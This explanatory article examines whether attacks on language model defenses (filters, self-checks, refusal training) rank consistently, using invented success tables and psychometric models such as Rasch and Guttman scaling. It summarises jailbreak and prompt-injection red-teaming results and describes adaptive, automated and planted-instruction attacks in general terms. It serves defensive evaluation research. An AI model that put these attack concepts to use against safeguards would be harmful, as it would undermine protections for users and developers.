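# Whether attack difficulty against language model defenses forms a single consistent ranking

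## Attackers, defenses and the table of success rates

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of what they can explain could be used to do harm, so the companies that run them add defenses to stop them from helping someone write malware or build a bomb, for example. Some people try to get past these defenses because they want the forbidden answer, and many others are researchers trying to find weaknesses before malicious users do. The researchers report how often their attempts worked. They often summarize the results as a robustness score, a single number meant to measure how well a system resists attack, or as a leaderboard that ranks systems from strongest to weakest.

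A leaderboard of defenses is accurate for every attacker only if all attackers find the defenses difficult in the same order. Suppose a developer has to choose between two defenses and hires two testers. The first tester almost never gets past defense A and often gets past defense B, while the second has the opposite results. Averaging their success rates still puts one defense on top, and a customer who reads the leaderboard cannot tell that its order is wrong for one of the testers. How often this happens is an empirical question. Defenses may fall into the same order of difficulty for every attacker, or success may depend mainly on which attacker meets which defense.

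Two comparisons from 2026 differ on whether models keep the same order when the attack method changes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They counted "universal" jailbreaks, prompt patterns that got a model to comply with more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. A thousand random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Five hundred combinations put together by experts produced 385 against Grok, 231 against Gemini and again none against the other two. The order was the same both times, but the experts and the random search drew on the same techniques, which made agreement more likely. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from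 the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked a group of commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and got two different orders.

### What protects a model

Refusal training changes the model itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. This helps, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that attackers routinely devise new attacks that succeed against new models. Part of the reason, according to the same group's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

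A filter is a program separate from the target, the language model under attack. It is often a smaller model that classifies text as harmless or harmful. It reads requests to the target or answers from it, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. Some filters read the target's internal activity instead of the text. Because a filter is separate from the target, a developer can often reuse it with other models.

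In a self-check, the target model screens its own answers. Before an answer is sent, the target is prompted to classify the draft as harmful or not, and drafts it classifies as harmful are withheld. Developers often combine several such measures, so a request that gets past one must still get past the next. Because attackers face the measures together, a combination counts as one defense.

An attack's success can also depend heavily on the target model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, tested a defense that only adds a safety reminder to the model's standing instructions. Against an attack method that relies on persuasion, the reminder removed 94% of the successes on a Llama model and about 1% on a Mistral model. A ranking therefore has to rank each defense together with its target model.

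### Who attacks it

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Jailbreaks are direct attacks in which the user words a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. Planted instructions work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads through the same channel. This distinction complicates a single ranking, since a filter that checks only the user's messages misses instructions planted in a web page.

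The attacker may be a person, a program or another language model. A person writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. A program can try thousands of small variations or, if it has access to the target's internals, compute which changes to the text make compliance more likely. A language model can write prompts and revise them based on the target's refusals. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense, which a fixed list of prompts does not do.

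Much of the published data pools attempts by method, so the "attacker" in many results tables is an attack method that researchers ran in much the same way against every target. This is a narrower meaning of "attacker" than a person with a motive and time to spend.

### Judges, budgets and the success rate

Because there are thousands of answers to read, a program, called a judge, usually decides whether each attack worked. A crude judge looks for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A more careful judge, typically a language model with written instructions, grades whether the answer is specific and convincing enough to be useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges and finds substantial differences in how well they agree with human labels, even though they largely shared one underlying model. Each false positive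 counts a failed attack as a success, which raises the reported success rate.

With a judge in place, one can compute an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the figure is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded at least once, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. Xu and colleagues define theirs over attempts. An attacker who fails nine times on one request and succeeds on the tenth try has a rate of 100% counted by request and 10% counted by attempt, so a success rate means very little unless it is clear which unit was used.

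Counting by request also brings in the budget, the number of attempts or other resources an attacker may spend on each request. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, though the attack itself has not improved. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries at prompt injection succeed about half the time. By the same formula, a chance of about 7% per try would be enough to produce that rate. The formula assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success, but in practice adaptive attackers learn from refusals and some requests are harder than others.

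An attacker's budget can also be measured in money. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search would cost about $58 per universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 and about $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Papers on defenses often also report the relative fall in an attack's success rate when the defense is switched on, which Xu and colleagues call the defense success rate. If an attack works on 80% of requests without the defense and on 20% with it, the defense success rate is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. For one attacker and one target, the rate without a defense is fixed, so this measure and the plain success rate put defenses in the same order. Across targets, the two orders can differ. A fall from 8% to 2% is also a 75% reduction, but the attack then works on only 2% of requests instead of 20%.

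### An invented success table

A success table has a row for each attacker, a column for each defense, and a success rate in each cell. Xu and colleagues built one with 13 attack methods and 10 targets. A made-up table with three attackers and three defenses is easier to reason about.

In this hypothetical example, attackers try 100 harmful requests on a single target, which uses one of three defenses at a time. A judge who makes no mistakes decides whether each attacker succeeds on each request. Each attacker keeps the same budget per request against all three defenses. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests on which an attacker succeeds against a defense. For now, these percentages are assumed to have no sampling error.

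| Attacker | Filter | Self-check | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Persistent attacker | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Specialist | 20 | 70 | 40 |

The beginner copies prompts that have circulated online for years, and the filter blocks nearly all of them. For this attacker, the filter is the hardest defense to beat, the self-check is second and trained refusal is the easiest.

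The persistent attacker gets past the filter 60% of the time by repeatedly rewording each request. Rewording works much less well against the self-check, which examines the answer. Against this attacker, the self-check is therefore the hardest defense to beat, trained refusal is second, and the filter is the easiest, although it stopped the beginner almost completely.

The specialist has spent months attacking self-checks and beats this one on 70 of 100 requests, but has no equally effective attack on the other two defenses. For the specialist, the order from hardest to easiest is filter, trained refusal, self-check.

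Each of the three attackers produces a different order, so a leaderboard with a single order can be right for at most one of them. The column averages don't show this disagreement, since they lie within four points of one another, while the persistent attacker's rates span 45 points and the specialist's span 50.

The table's columns show that the attacks rank in nearly the same order against every defense. The specialist does best against the self-check and trained refusal, followed by the persistent attacker and then the beginner. Against the filter, the persistent attacker does best and the specialist comes second.

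A consistent ranking of attackers does not guarantee a consistent ranking of defenses. The persistent attacker succeeds more often than the beginner against every defense in the table, but whether the filter or the self-check is harder to beat depends on which of them is attacking. A company that knows which of its testers is best may therefore still not know which of its defenses is best.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 attack methods against 10 models, using the same judge throughout. On GPT-4, methods that revise a prompt based on the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, while methods that generate many candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0%. The order reversed on the newer GPT-5.1, where the revision methods averaged 26.8% and the many-candidate methods 50.9%.

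The reversal depends on two of the five attacks in the generate-and-keep group. These two are variants of one attack, with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, so without that pair, the methods that use feedback come out slightly ahead on GPT-5.1 as well. One attack doing very well against one model is still a departure from a common order, but a much narrower one than a reversal between two whole families of attack.

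### Possible answers

The simplest possibility is that one scale is enough. Each attacker would have a skill level, each defense would have a difficulty, and the gap between them would determine the success rate, apart from chance. A developer could then test the defenses with one competent attacker and know how they rank for all the others. A table like the invented one would appear only because of sampling error or a bad judge.

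Alternatively, a single scale may capture the main pattern, with modest deviations for particular pairs of attacker and defense. Defenses far apart on the scale would keep their order for practically every attacker, but close neighbours would swap for some. A leaderboard would then be fairly reliable for distinguishing the top defenses from the bottom ones, but unreliable for ordering the fourth and fifth.

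Alternatively, the result may depend mostly on whether a particular attacker happens to have a method that works on a particular defense, and only a little on the attacker's general skill or the defense's general difficulty. A defense's robustness score would then reflect the mix of attackers in the test, and a different mix could put a different defense first.

Earlier comparisons of defenses provide only limited evidence on whether a single ranking holds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two of them, one with 19 attacks and 9 defenses and the other with 9 attacks and 9 defenses, and both found no universally best defense. If the differences are more than noise, this counts against a strict single scale. But two defenses near the top changing places for a single attack would be enough to produce this finding. That can happen when success rates deviate modestly from a single scale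 or when they depend mainly on the pairing of attack and defense. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how large the swaps are and how many of the defenses they involve.

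## What it means for defenses to rank the same way for every attacker

Psychologists face a similar problem when they rank test questions by difficulty, because a question that most people find hard may be easy for some. Their conditions for a consistent ranking also apply to defenses if we treat each attacker as a person taking the test, each defense as a question, and getting past a defense as a correct answer. The hardest defense is then the one attackers get past least often.

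### A perfect Guttman scale

The strictest condition comes from the social scientist Louis Guttman. In a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a hard question also passes every easier one. Questions about smoking work roughly this way, since anyone who smokes more than twenty cigarettes a day also smokes more than ten. The encyclopedia article *Guttman Scale* explains that the last statement a person endorses is then enough to reconstruct all their answers.

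On a perfect scale of defenses, an attacker who breaks the hardest one breaks all the others, and an attacker who breaks exactly two breaks the two easiest. Three defenses allow eight patterns of success and failure, but only four fit a given order: the attacker breaks none, the easiest, the two easiest, or all three. With ten defenses, 11 patterns out of 1,024 fit. Guttman wanted the analysis to rank people as well as questions. In a 1944 passage quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, he wrote that it would "establish an order among the rows and the columns".

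Guttman's condition applies to passes and fails, so a table of success rates needs a pass mark first, and the choice of mark can make the table look much more orderly than it is. Suppose that an attacker in the invented table "breaks" a defense by succeeding on at least 50% of requests. The beginner then breaks nothing, the persistent attacker breaks only the filter, and the specialist breaks only the self-check. No single order of the defenses fits both the persistent attacker and the specialist. With a pass mark of 15%, however, the beginner breaks only trained refusal and the other two attackers break everything. These results form a perfect Guttman scale, with trained refusal easiest and the other two defenses tied, even though the success rates have not changed.

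Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011), in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, point out that the Guttman model only describes data without error, and real data contain a lot of it. Attack results contain error too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A single lucky success against a hard defense is enough to make the results no longer fit the Guttman model.

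### Success rates that never cross

A more realistic condition allows for luck. It goes by the name of invariant item ordering, which Sijtsma and Junker (1996) surveyed in *A survey of theory and methods of invariant item ordering*, and it requires only that the success rates come in the same order for everyone. Ligtvoet (2010), in *Essays on Invariant Item Ordering*, defines it formally for test questions: at every level of ability, the expected scores on the questions follow one fixed order, with ties allowed. For defenses numbered from hardest to easiest, the corresponding condition is

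P(a, 1) ≤ P(a, 2) ≤ … ≤ P(a, k) for every attacker a,

where P(a, d) is the success rate of attacker a against defense d, and k is the number of defenses. An attacker may still get past a hard defense on one request and fail against an easy one on the next. On a graph with skill along the bottom and success rate up the side, each defense has its own curve, and the curves may touch but not cross.

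Ranking defenses the same way for every attacker is a stronger requirement than ranking attackers consistently. In 1971 the political scientist Robert Mokken proposed two models that differ in this way. In the weaker model, which Sijtsma and colleagues describe as a model for ranking people, all the questions measure one ability, and the chance of passing a question never falls as ability rises. The stronger model, double monotonicity, adds that the curves plotting the chance of passing each question against ability do not cross. If each question is simply passed or failed, the questions then have the same order of difficulty for everyone. That order is not guaranteed when answers earn partial credit, because the curves for average scores can cross even when the curves for the separate steps do not. The same problem arises in a test of defenses if the judge grades answers from 0 to 4 instead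 of counting successes.

People often assume, without checking, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Ligtvoet notes that in many intelligence tests, older children skip the easiest questions, and a child stops after failing, say, three in a row. These rules are fair only if the order of difficulty is the same for every child. A developer makes the same assumption by not trying a tester on a harder defense after that tester fails against a supposedly easy one.

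Ligtvoet also proposes a test for crossings that takes each pair of questions, groups people by their total score on all the other questions, and checks whether the order of the pair reverses in any group, ignoring very small reversals. In simulations with ten questions and 433 people, at the recommended threshold, the test wrongly reported a crossing in about 10% of data sets when the questions were moderately good at separating people by ability, and in 35% when they were weak. It detected real violations more than 90% of the time in both cases. Attack researchers don't need to group attackers, because they can run many requests for each one and compare that attacker's own success rates across defenses.

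A long strict order is still hard to establish. Ligtvoet concludes that, with realistic sample sizes, data can support a strict order without ties for at most six questions. Most of the people in such a study would also have to come from the extremes of ability, where people are scarcest. The limit of six comes from psychological tests and may differ for attacks, but a leaderboard that puts ten systems in the same strict order for every attacker would need a great deal of evidence.

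### Agreement on average

The weakest condition is that the defenses can be ranked by their average results across attackers. Apart from ties, every table of results meets this condition, even one filled with random numbers, so the existence of a leaderboard is no evidence that attackers agree. Sijtsma and colleagues call it an aggregation error to assume that an order found in a group also holds for each member. In their example, John's height still has to be measured even if the mean height in his group is known to be 182 cm.

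In the invented table, the average success rates are 28.3% for the filter, 30% for trained refusal and 31.7% for the self-check. Only the specialist finds the defenses difficult in that order. If one converts the percentages to logits before averaging, the averages are −1.31 for the filter, −1.03 for the self-check and −0.88 for trained refusal. Two defenses have changed places, and the new order is the beginner's. (The logit, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), turns a success rate p into a number without upper or lower limit.)

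The average ranking also depends on the mix of attackers. Adding a second persistent attacker with the same success rates as the first raises the filter's average to 36.3%, compared with 27.5% for the self-check and 30% for trained refusal. The filter goes from the hardest defense to attack on average to the easiest, although no attacker's results have changed.

Neither problem arises if the defenses rank the same way for every attacker. If every attacker succeeds less often against defense A than against defense B, A has the lower average for any mix of attackers, whether one averages percentages or logits. But if one attacker succeeds less often against A and another less often against B, either defense can have the lower average, depending on how much weight each attacker gets.

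### Interactions that depend on the scale

Attackers can differ in how much easier they find one defense than another while still agreeing on which is easier. Suppose one attacker succeeds 10% of the time against defense A and 20% against defense B, while a more skilled attacker succeeds 50% and 69.2% of the time. Both find B easier, but the gap is 10 percentage points for the first attacker and 19.2 for the second. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the success rates are not just the sum of an attacker's skill and a defense's difficulty.

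The interaction disappears in logits. The first attacker's odds of success, p/(1 − p), rise from 1/9 to 1/4, and the second attacker's rise from 1 to 9/4. Both odds increase by a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81, so both gaps are 0.81 logits.

If these percentages are the chances of success on a single independent try, they also determine the chance of at least one success in ten tries. By that measure, the gap between the two defenses is much larger for the weaker attacker, because the stronger one succeeds on nearly every request against either defense.

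| Scale | Gap for the weaker attacker | Gap for the stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one try, percentage points | 10 | 19.2 |
| Success in one try, logits | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| At least one success in ten tries, percentage points | 24.1 | 0.1 |

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. In its hypothetical experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their rate of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. This doesn't establish that they forget faster in that condition, because the experiment measures correct answers and not the information left in memory. Loftus drew four possible curves relating correct answers to remaining information. Under two of them, people did forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third they forgot equally fast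 in both, and under the fourth they forgot faster in the other condition.

An interaction is removable if some increasing change of scale gets rid of it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal steps in speed are unequal steps in time. They also checked the 66 significant two-by-two interactions reported in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and classified only four as nonremovable. Likewise, if a filter lowers one attacker's success rate by more percentage points than another's, that is not evidence that the two attackers would rank defenses differently.

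An increasing change of scale cannot remove a crossing, because it never changes which of two numbers is larger. In the invented table, the beginner succeeds less often against the filter than against the self-check (5% and 10%), while the persistent attacker succeeds more often against the filter (60% and 15%). The two defenses will therefore rank in opposite orders for these attackers on a logit, logarithmic or any other increasing scale. The defense success rate can reorder defenses on different targets because it does not apply the same change to every rate.

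Some nonremovable interactions do not change the order of defenses. If one attacker succeeds 30% of the time against defense A and 40% against defense B, while another succeeds 20% and 60% of the time, A is harder for both attackers, and a single leaderboard of the defenses would be right for both. But the first attacker does better than the second against A and worse against B, so no single scale on which skill and difficulty simply add up can reproduce these four success rates.

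A borderline case occurs when one attacker has the same success rate against both defenses. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that this often happens because a task is too hard or too easy to show a difference. A beginner who fails every time against two strong defenses gives almost no information about which is stronger, so that tie should not count as agreement or disagreement with another attacker's ranking.

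### The double difference

For two attackers and two defenses, a double difference measures the size of the interaction. Using logits, subtract each attacker's result against defense B from the same attacker's result against defense A, then subtract one attacker's answer from the other's:

D = [logit P(2, A) − logit P(2, B)] − [logit P(1, A) − logit P(1, B)].

The beginner is attacker 1, the persistent attacker is attacker 2, the filter is A and the self-check is B. The beginner's difference is −2.94 − (−2.20), or about −0.75. The persistent attacker's is 0.41 − (−1.73), or about 2.14. The double difference is therefore about 2.9 logits. Facing the filter instead of the self-check roughly halves the beginner's odds of success and multiplies the persistent attacker's by 8.5.

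Two attackers' rankings cross when their separate differences have opposite signs. The signs are opposite here, so the attackers disagree about which defense is harder. The double difference between the beginner and the specialist on the same two defenses is about 1.5 logits in size, but both of their separate differences are negative, so both find the filter harder. A crossing can also occur when the double difference is tiny. If one attacker scores 29% and 31% and another scores 31% and 29%, the double difference is only about 0.19 logits. A useful report therefore gives both the size of the double difference and the signs of the separate differences.

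In the averages from Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 differ by about 1.9 logits for methods that revise a prompt and about −0.2 logits for methods that keep the best of many candidates. The double difference is about 2.2 logits. This is a crossing because the two groups of methods rank the models in opposite orders, though the second group's difference is small.

A success rate of 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so researchers commonly add half a success and half a failure to the counts before computing it. The double difference then depends partly on how many attempts they made, and it can look precise even when the data contain only failures.

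### Measures for a whole table

Kendall's W, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures how far several rankings agree. Each attacker ranks the defenses from 1 for the hardest to k for the easiest, and one adds up the ranks that each defense receives. With m attackers and no ties,

W = 12S / [m²(k³ − k)],

where S is the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their mean. W is 1 if all the attackers agree and 0 if every defense gets the same total. In the invented table the totals are 5 for the filter, 6 for the self-check and 7 for trained refusal. S is therefore 2, and W is about 0.11. Three attackers who ranked the defenses at random would get 1/3 on average, so these three agree less than chance would lead one to expect.

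*Invariant Ordering of Item-Total Regressions* (Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues, 2011) proposed W as a measure of one observable consequence of invariant item ordering. Under double monotonicity with pass/fail questions, groups of people with different total scores should all find the questions difficult in the same order. But W can be very high even when attackers disagree about which defense is best. If half the attackers swap the two hardest of ten defenses and all agree on the rest, W is still 0.994. W also uses only ranks, so a swap between 29% and 31% counts as much as a swap between 5% and 60%.

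A more direct measure is the share of crossed pairs, which is how often two attackers rank two defenses in opposite orders, counted over every pair of attackers and every pair of defenses. The invented table has three pairs of attackers and three pairs of defenses, which gives nine comparisons, and six of them are crossed. With random rankings, half would be crossed on average. This measure also treats small and large swaps alike unless one sets a minimum gap, which requires choosing a scale again. For example, the beginner's rates of 5% and 10% are only five points apart, but one is double the other.

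Mokken scaling has its own summary statistic, the coefficient H, which compares the number of times people pass a harder question and fail an easier one with the number expected if the questions were unrelated. H is 1 for a perfect Guttman scale and, according to Sijtsma and colleagues, roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in real data. It measures how precisely a test ranks people, but researchers have sometimes taken a high value to mean that everyone finds the questions difficult in the same order. Sijtsma and colleagues constructed a counterexample with one pair of questions whose curves cross and another whose curves do not, and both pairs had an H of 0.40. A high H for a table of attacks would therefore support a ranking of the attackers, but would not show whether the defenses rank the same way for every attacker.

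Variance components address how much of the variation in a table comes from each source. They belong to generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. Each success rate is the sum of four parts:

rate = overall mean + attacker effect + defense effect + remainder.

The variance components estimate how much each of the last three parts varies. For the invented percentages, attackers account for about 10% of the estimated variance, defenses for none, and the remainder for about 90%. (The calculation gives a negative figure for defenses, which analysts usually replace with zero.) When the percentages are converted to logits, attackers account for about 25% and the remainder for about 75%. A real study would need a much larger table, because estimates from three attackers and three defenses are very unstable.

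These components also indicate how well an average ranking would hold up with other attackers of the same sort. If V(defense) is the variance component for defenses and V(remainder) the one for the remainder, the reliability of an average over m attackers is

V(defense) / [V(defense) + V(remainder)/m].

When the two components are equal, the reliability is 0.5 with one attacker and about 0.91 with ten. Testing with more attackers makes the average order more repeatable but does not make any individual attacker more likely to share it. A large remainder does not prove that there are crossings, because some or all of it may come from removable interactions.

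The most serious limitation of all these measures is that, when a table has only one observed success rate per cell, the remainder mixes interaction with noise, and the table alone is not enough to separate them. Suppose one attacker succeeds 20% of the time against defense A and 26% against defense B, while another succeeds 26% and 20% of the time. Each attacker may really do better against a different defense, or all four underlying rates may be 23% and the differences may be due to chance. Kendall's W and the share of crossed pairs would show disagreement in either case.

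To distinguish noise from an interaction, researchers have to run the same attacker against the same defense more than once, with new attempts each time. Differences between these runs give an estimate of the noise, and only variation beyond that is evidence of an interaction. If researchers publish the outcome of every request, readers can roughly estimate how far chance alone could move each rate. But readers can't tell from those outcomes how much a person's results would change on another day, or how much a program's would change with a different random starting point.

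## Placing attackers and defenses on one scale with item response theory

Repeated runs show how much of the variation in a table of attack successes could be noise. To find out whether anything else makes the results depart from a single scale, researchers need to compare the table with what they would expect if only attacker skill, defense difficulty and chance mattered. They can calculate this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Treating attackers as the people and defenses as the questions places both on the same scale.

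### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Each attacker a has a skill θ(a), each defense d has a difficulty δ(d), and nothing else affects the chance of success:

logit P(a, d) = θ(a) − δ(d).

An attacker whose skill equals the defense's difficulty succeeds half the time. An attacker one logit above it succeeds 73% of the time, and an attacker two logits above it 88%.

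This model exactly fits the two attackers who succeeded 10% and 50% of the time against one defense and 20% and 69.2% of the time against another. If the stronger attacker and the harder defense are both placed at 0, the model reproduces all four success rates with the weaker attacker at −2.20 and the easier defense at −0.81.

The Rasch model forbids crossings. For one attacker and two defenses, it gives

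logit P(a, A) − logit P(a, B) = [θ(a) − δ(A)] − [θ(a) − δ(B)] = δ(B) − δ(A).

The attacker's skill cancels, so the difference between A and B is the same for every attacker. Every double difference is therefore zero, and if A is harder than B for one attacker, it is harder for all of them.

Rasch wanted this property, holding that a comparison of two questions should not depend on which people answered them. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, shows that it does not require the logit and holds whenever the chance of success is a strictly increasing function of skill minus difficulty. For example, suppose attackers get ten tries instead of one, and the Rasch model holds for single independent tries. The chance of at least one success then follows a lopsided curve, but it is still a strictly increasing function of skill minus difficulty, so the defenses keep their order.

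But a consistent ranking doesn't require the Rasch model to hold. In one earlier pair of attackers, the first had rates of 30% and 40% against the two defenses, and the second had 20% and 60%. Both attackers rank the defenses the same way, even though their double difference is about 1.35 logits in size.

### The same formula in chess

Chess players have used an equivalent formula for decades. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player i has a positive strength π(i), and the chance that i beats j is

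π(i) / [π(i) + π(j)].

Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley–Terry model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Writing each strength in the model as e raised to a skill or a difficulty turns it into the Rasch model. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* explains that the two differ because Zermelo compared players with other players, while Rasch compared people with questions. Attackers likewise face only defenses, so one can compare two attackers only through the defenses they have faced.

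The Elo system, still common in chess, updates ratings after every game. Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, describes how to use it for students and questions by treating each answer as a match. For an attack, the update is

new skill = old skill + s × (result − P),

new difficulty = old difficulty − s × (result − P),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, P is the predicted chance of success, and s is the step size. Take an attacker with skill 0, a defense with difficulty 1 and a step size of 0.4. The predicted chance is 27%. A success is surprising, so it raises the skill to 0.29 and lowers the difficulty to 0.71. A failure moves each by only 0.11 in the other direction. Chess federations stretch the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which makes one logit worth about 174 points.

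Pelanek notes that basic IRT models assume constant skill, whereas Elo ratings can follow a skill that changes. That suits attackers who learn and defenses that developers patch. But Elo ratings, like averages, exist for any set of results, so they don't show that one scale is enough. (Some other rating systems give up the single scale and allow cycles.)

### Defenses with different slopes

Skill may matter more against some defenses than against others. A filter with one well-hidden weakness might stop nearly everyone below a certain level and hardly anyone above it. A model that refuses erratically might let beginners through fairly often and still frustrate experts now and then. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, allows for this by giving each defense a discrimination α(d), a positive number that sets how steeply success rises with skill:

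logit P(a, d) = α(d) × [θ(a) − δ(d)].

Suppose a steep defense has discrimination 2 and difficulty 1, while a gradual one has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0.5.

| Attacker's skill | Success against the steep defense | Success against the gradual defense |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 32% |
| 0 | 12% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 68% |

The curves cross where 2(θ − 1) = 0.5(θ − 0.5), at a skill of about 1.17. The steep defense is harder to beat below that skill but easier above it, despite having the higher difficulty parameter.

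The difficulty parameter in a 2PL model is the skill at which an attacker succeeds half the time, but a developer may care about a different success rate. To succeed 10% of the time, an attacker needs a skill of −0.1 against the steep defense and only −3.9 against the gradual one. At a 90% success rate the order reverses, and the attacker needs 2.1 against the steep defense and 4.9 against the gradual one. Sorting defenses by their difficulty parameters therefore ranks them only at the 50% success rate, while a leaderboard's readers probably expect the ranking to apply more broadly.

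Any two defenses with unequal discriminations cross somewhere. On a graph of logits against skill they are straight lines with different slopes, which meet once, at

θ = [α(A)δ(A) − α(B)δ(B)] / [α(A) − α(B)].

The crossing may not matter in practice. If two defenses have discriminations of 1.1 and 1 and difficulties of 1 and 0, their curves cross at a skill of 11, where an attacker would beat either defense more than 99.99% of the time. Unequal slopes matter for a leaderboard only if some real attackers have skills below the crossing and others have skills above it.

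The 2PL model also allows the ranking of two defenses to reverse only at a single skill level. All attackers below that level must agree on which defense is harder, and all attackers above it must agree on the opposite ranking. If discriminations are positive, the more skilled of two attackers must have the higher success rate against every defense. In the invented table, the persistent attacker does better than the specialist against the filter but worse against the other two defenses. No set of positive discriminations can reproduce this pattern, because the two attackers differ in what they are good at as well as in how good they are.

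### Estimating skill and difficulty

The Rasch model allows an estimate of the difficulty gap between two defenses without any estimate of skill. Suppose each attacker tries each defense once. The chance of beating only A, divided by the chance of beating only B, is

P(a, A)[1 − P(a, B)] / {P(a, B)[1 − P(a, A)]} = e^[δ(B) − δ(A)],

and the attacker's skill has dropped out again. If 10 attackers beat only A and 30 beat only B, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10 logits. Attackers who beat both or neither do not affect it.

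Most software estimates skills and difficulties together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable under the model. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) lists several versions. Joint estimation fits skills and difficulties at once. Marginal estimation treats the skills as draws from a distribution, often a bell curve. Conditional estimation uses each attacker's total score to eliminate the skills from the calculation, but has numerical problems when many results are missing.

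Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, among attackers of equal skill, success against one defense does not help predict success against another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this condition often fails when test items are paraphrases of each other or reward the same narrow trick. Two filters built on the same classifier would probably share weaknesses, so counting them as independent tests would overstate how much the results reveal about an attacker's general skill.

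When every attacker makes the same number of attempts against every defense, Rasch difficulties rank the defenses in the same order as average success rates do. The Rasch model fitted to the invented table puts the filter at about 0.09, trained refusal at 0 and the self-check at about −0.09.

IRT is more useful when some pairs in the table are untested. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates security systems that have faced different attacks. One system faces only port scans, traffic floods and basic phishing, while a more secure one faces basic phishing and three harder attacks. A plain average favors the first system because its tests were easier. An IRT model can correct for this by estimating how hard the attacks are, if its assumptions hold for the untested pairs.

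### Fixing the scale and linking the results

Adding 5 to every skill and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies, and analysts have to choose it, for instance by setting the average difficulty to 0. In the 2PL model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the skills and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. A difficulty of 1.5 can therefore mean different things in different studies.

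The same problem can arise inside a single data set. Suppose one laboratory tests attackers 1 to 3 on defenses A and B, and another tests attackers 4 to 6 on C and D. Adding any constant to all the second laboratory's estimates would leave every prediction unchanged, so the results don't show whether A is harder than C. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) gives the general condition. In a graph that links each attacker to the defenses it was tested on, the estimates share one scale if and only if all the attackers and defenses are connected, directly or through others.

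A single attacker tested in both laboratories would link their results, but any change in that attacker would shift every comparison between the two. A fixed script is a better link than a person who learned something between the tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses prompts in several languages as links. It considers only prompts that models handled safely between 5% and 95% of the time, and uses a statistical test to look for prompts that behaved alike in English and each other language.

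Even in a connected table, a defense that nobody ever beats has no finite best estimate of difficulty, because the likelihood keeps rising as the estimate rises. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in their random and expert searches, so a Rasch model of those counts could not rank one above the other. Analysts usually keep the estimates finite by adding a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. The position of an unbeaten defense then depends partly on the prior.

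### Too few attackers for stable slopes

Estimating slopes takes much more data than estimating difficulties. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites 200 respondents as the usual minimum for a stable 2PL model. Its own 2PL fit, with 15 language models as respondents, failed to converge after about two million function evaluations and produced difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, while the Rasch version converged.

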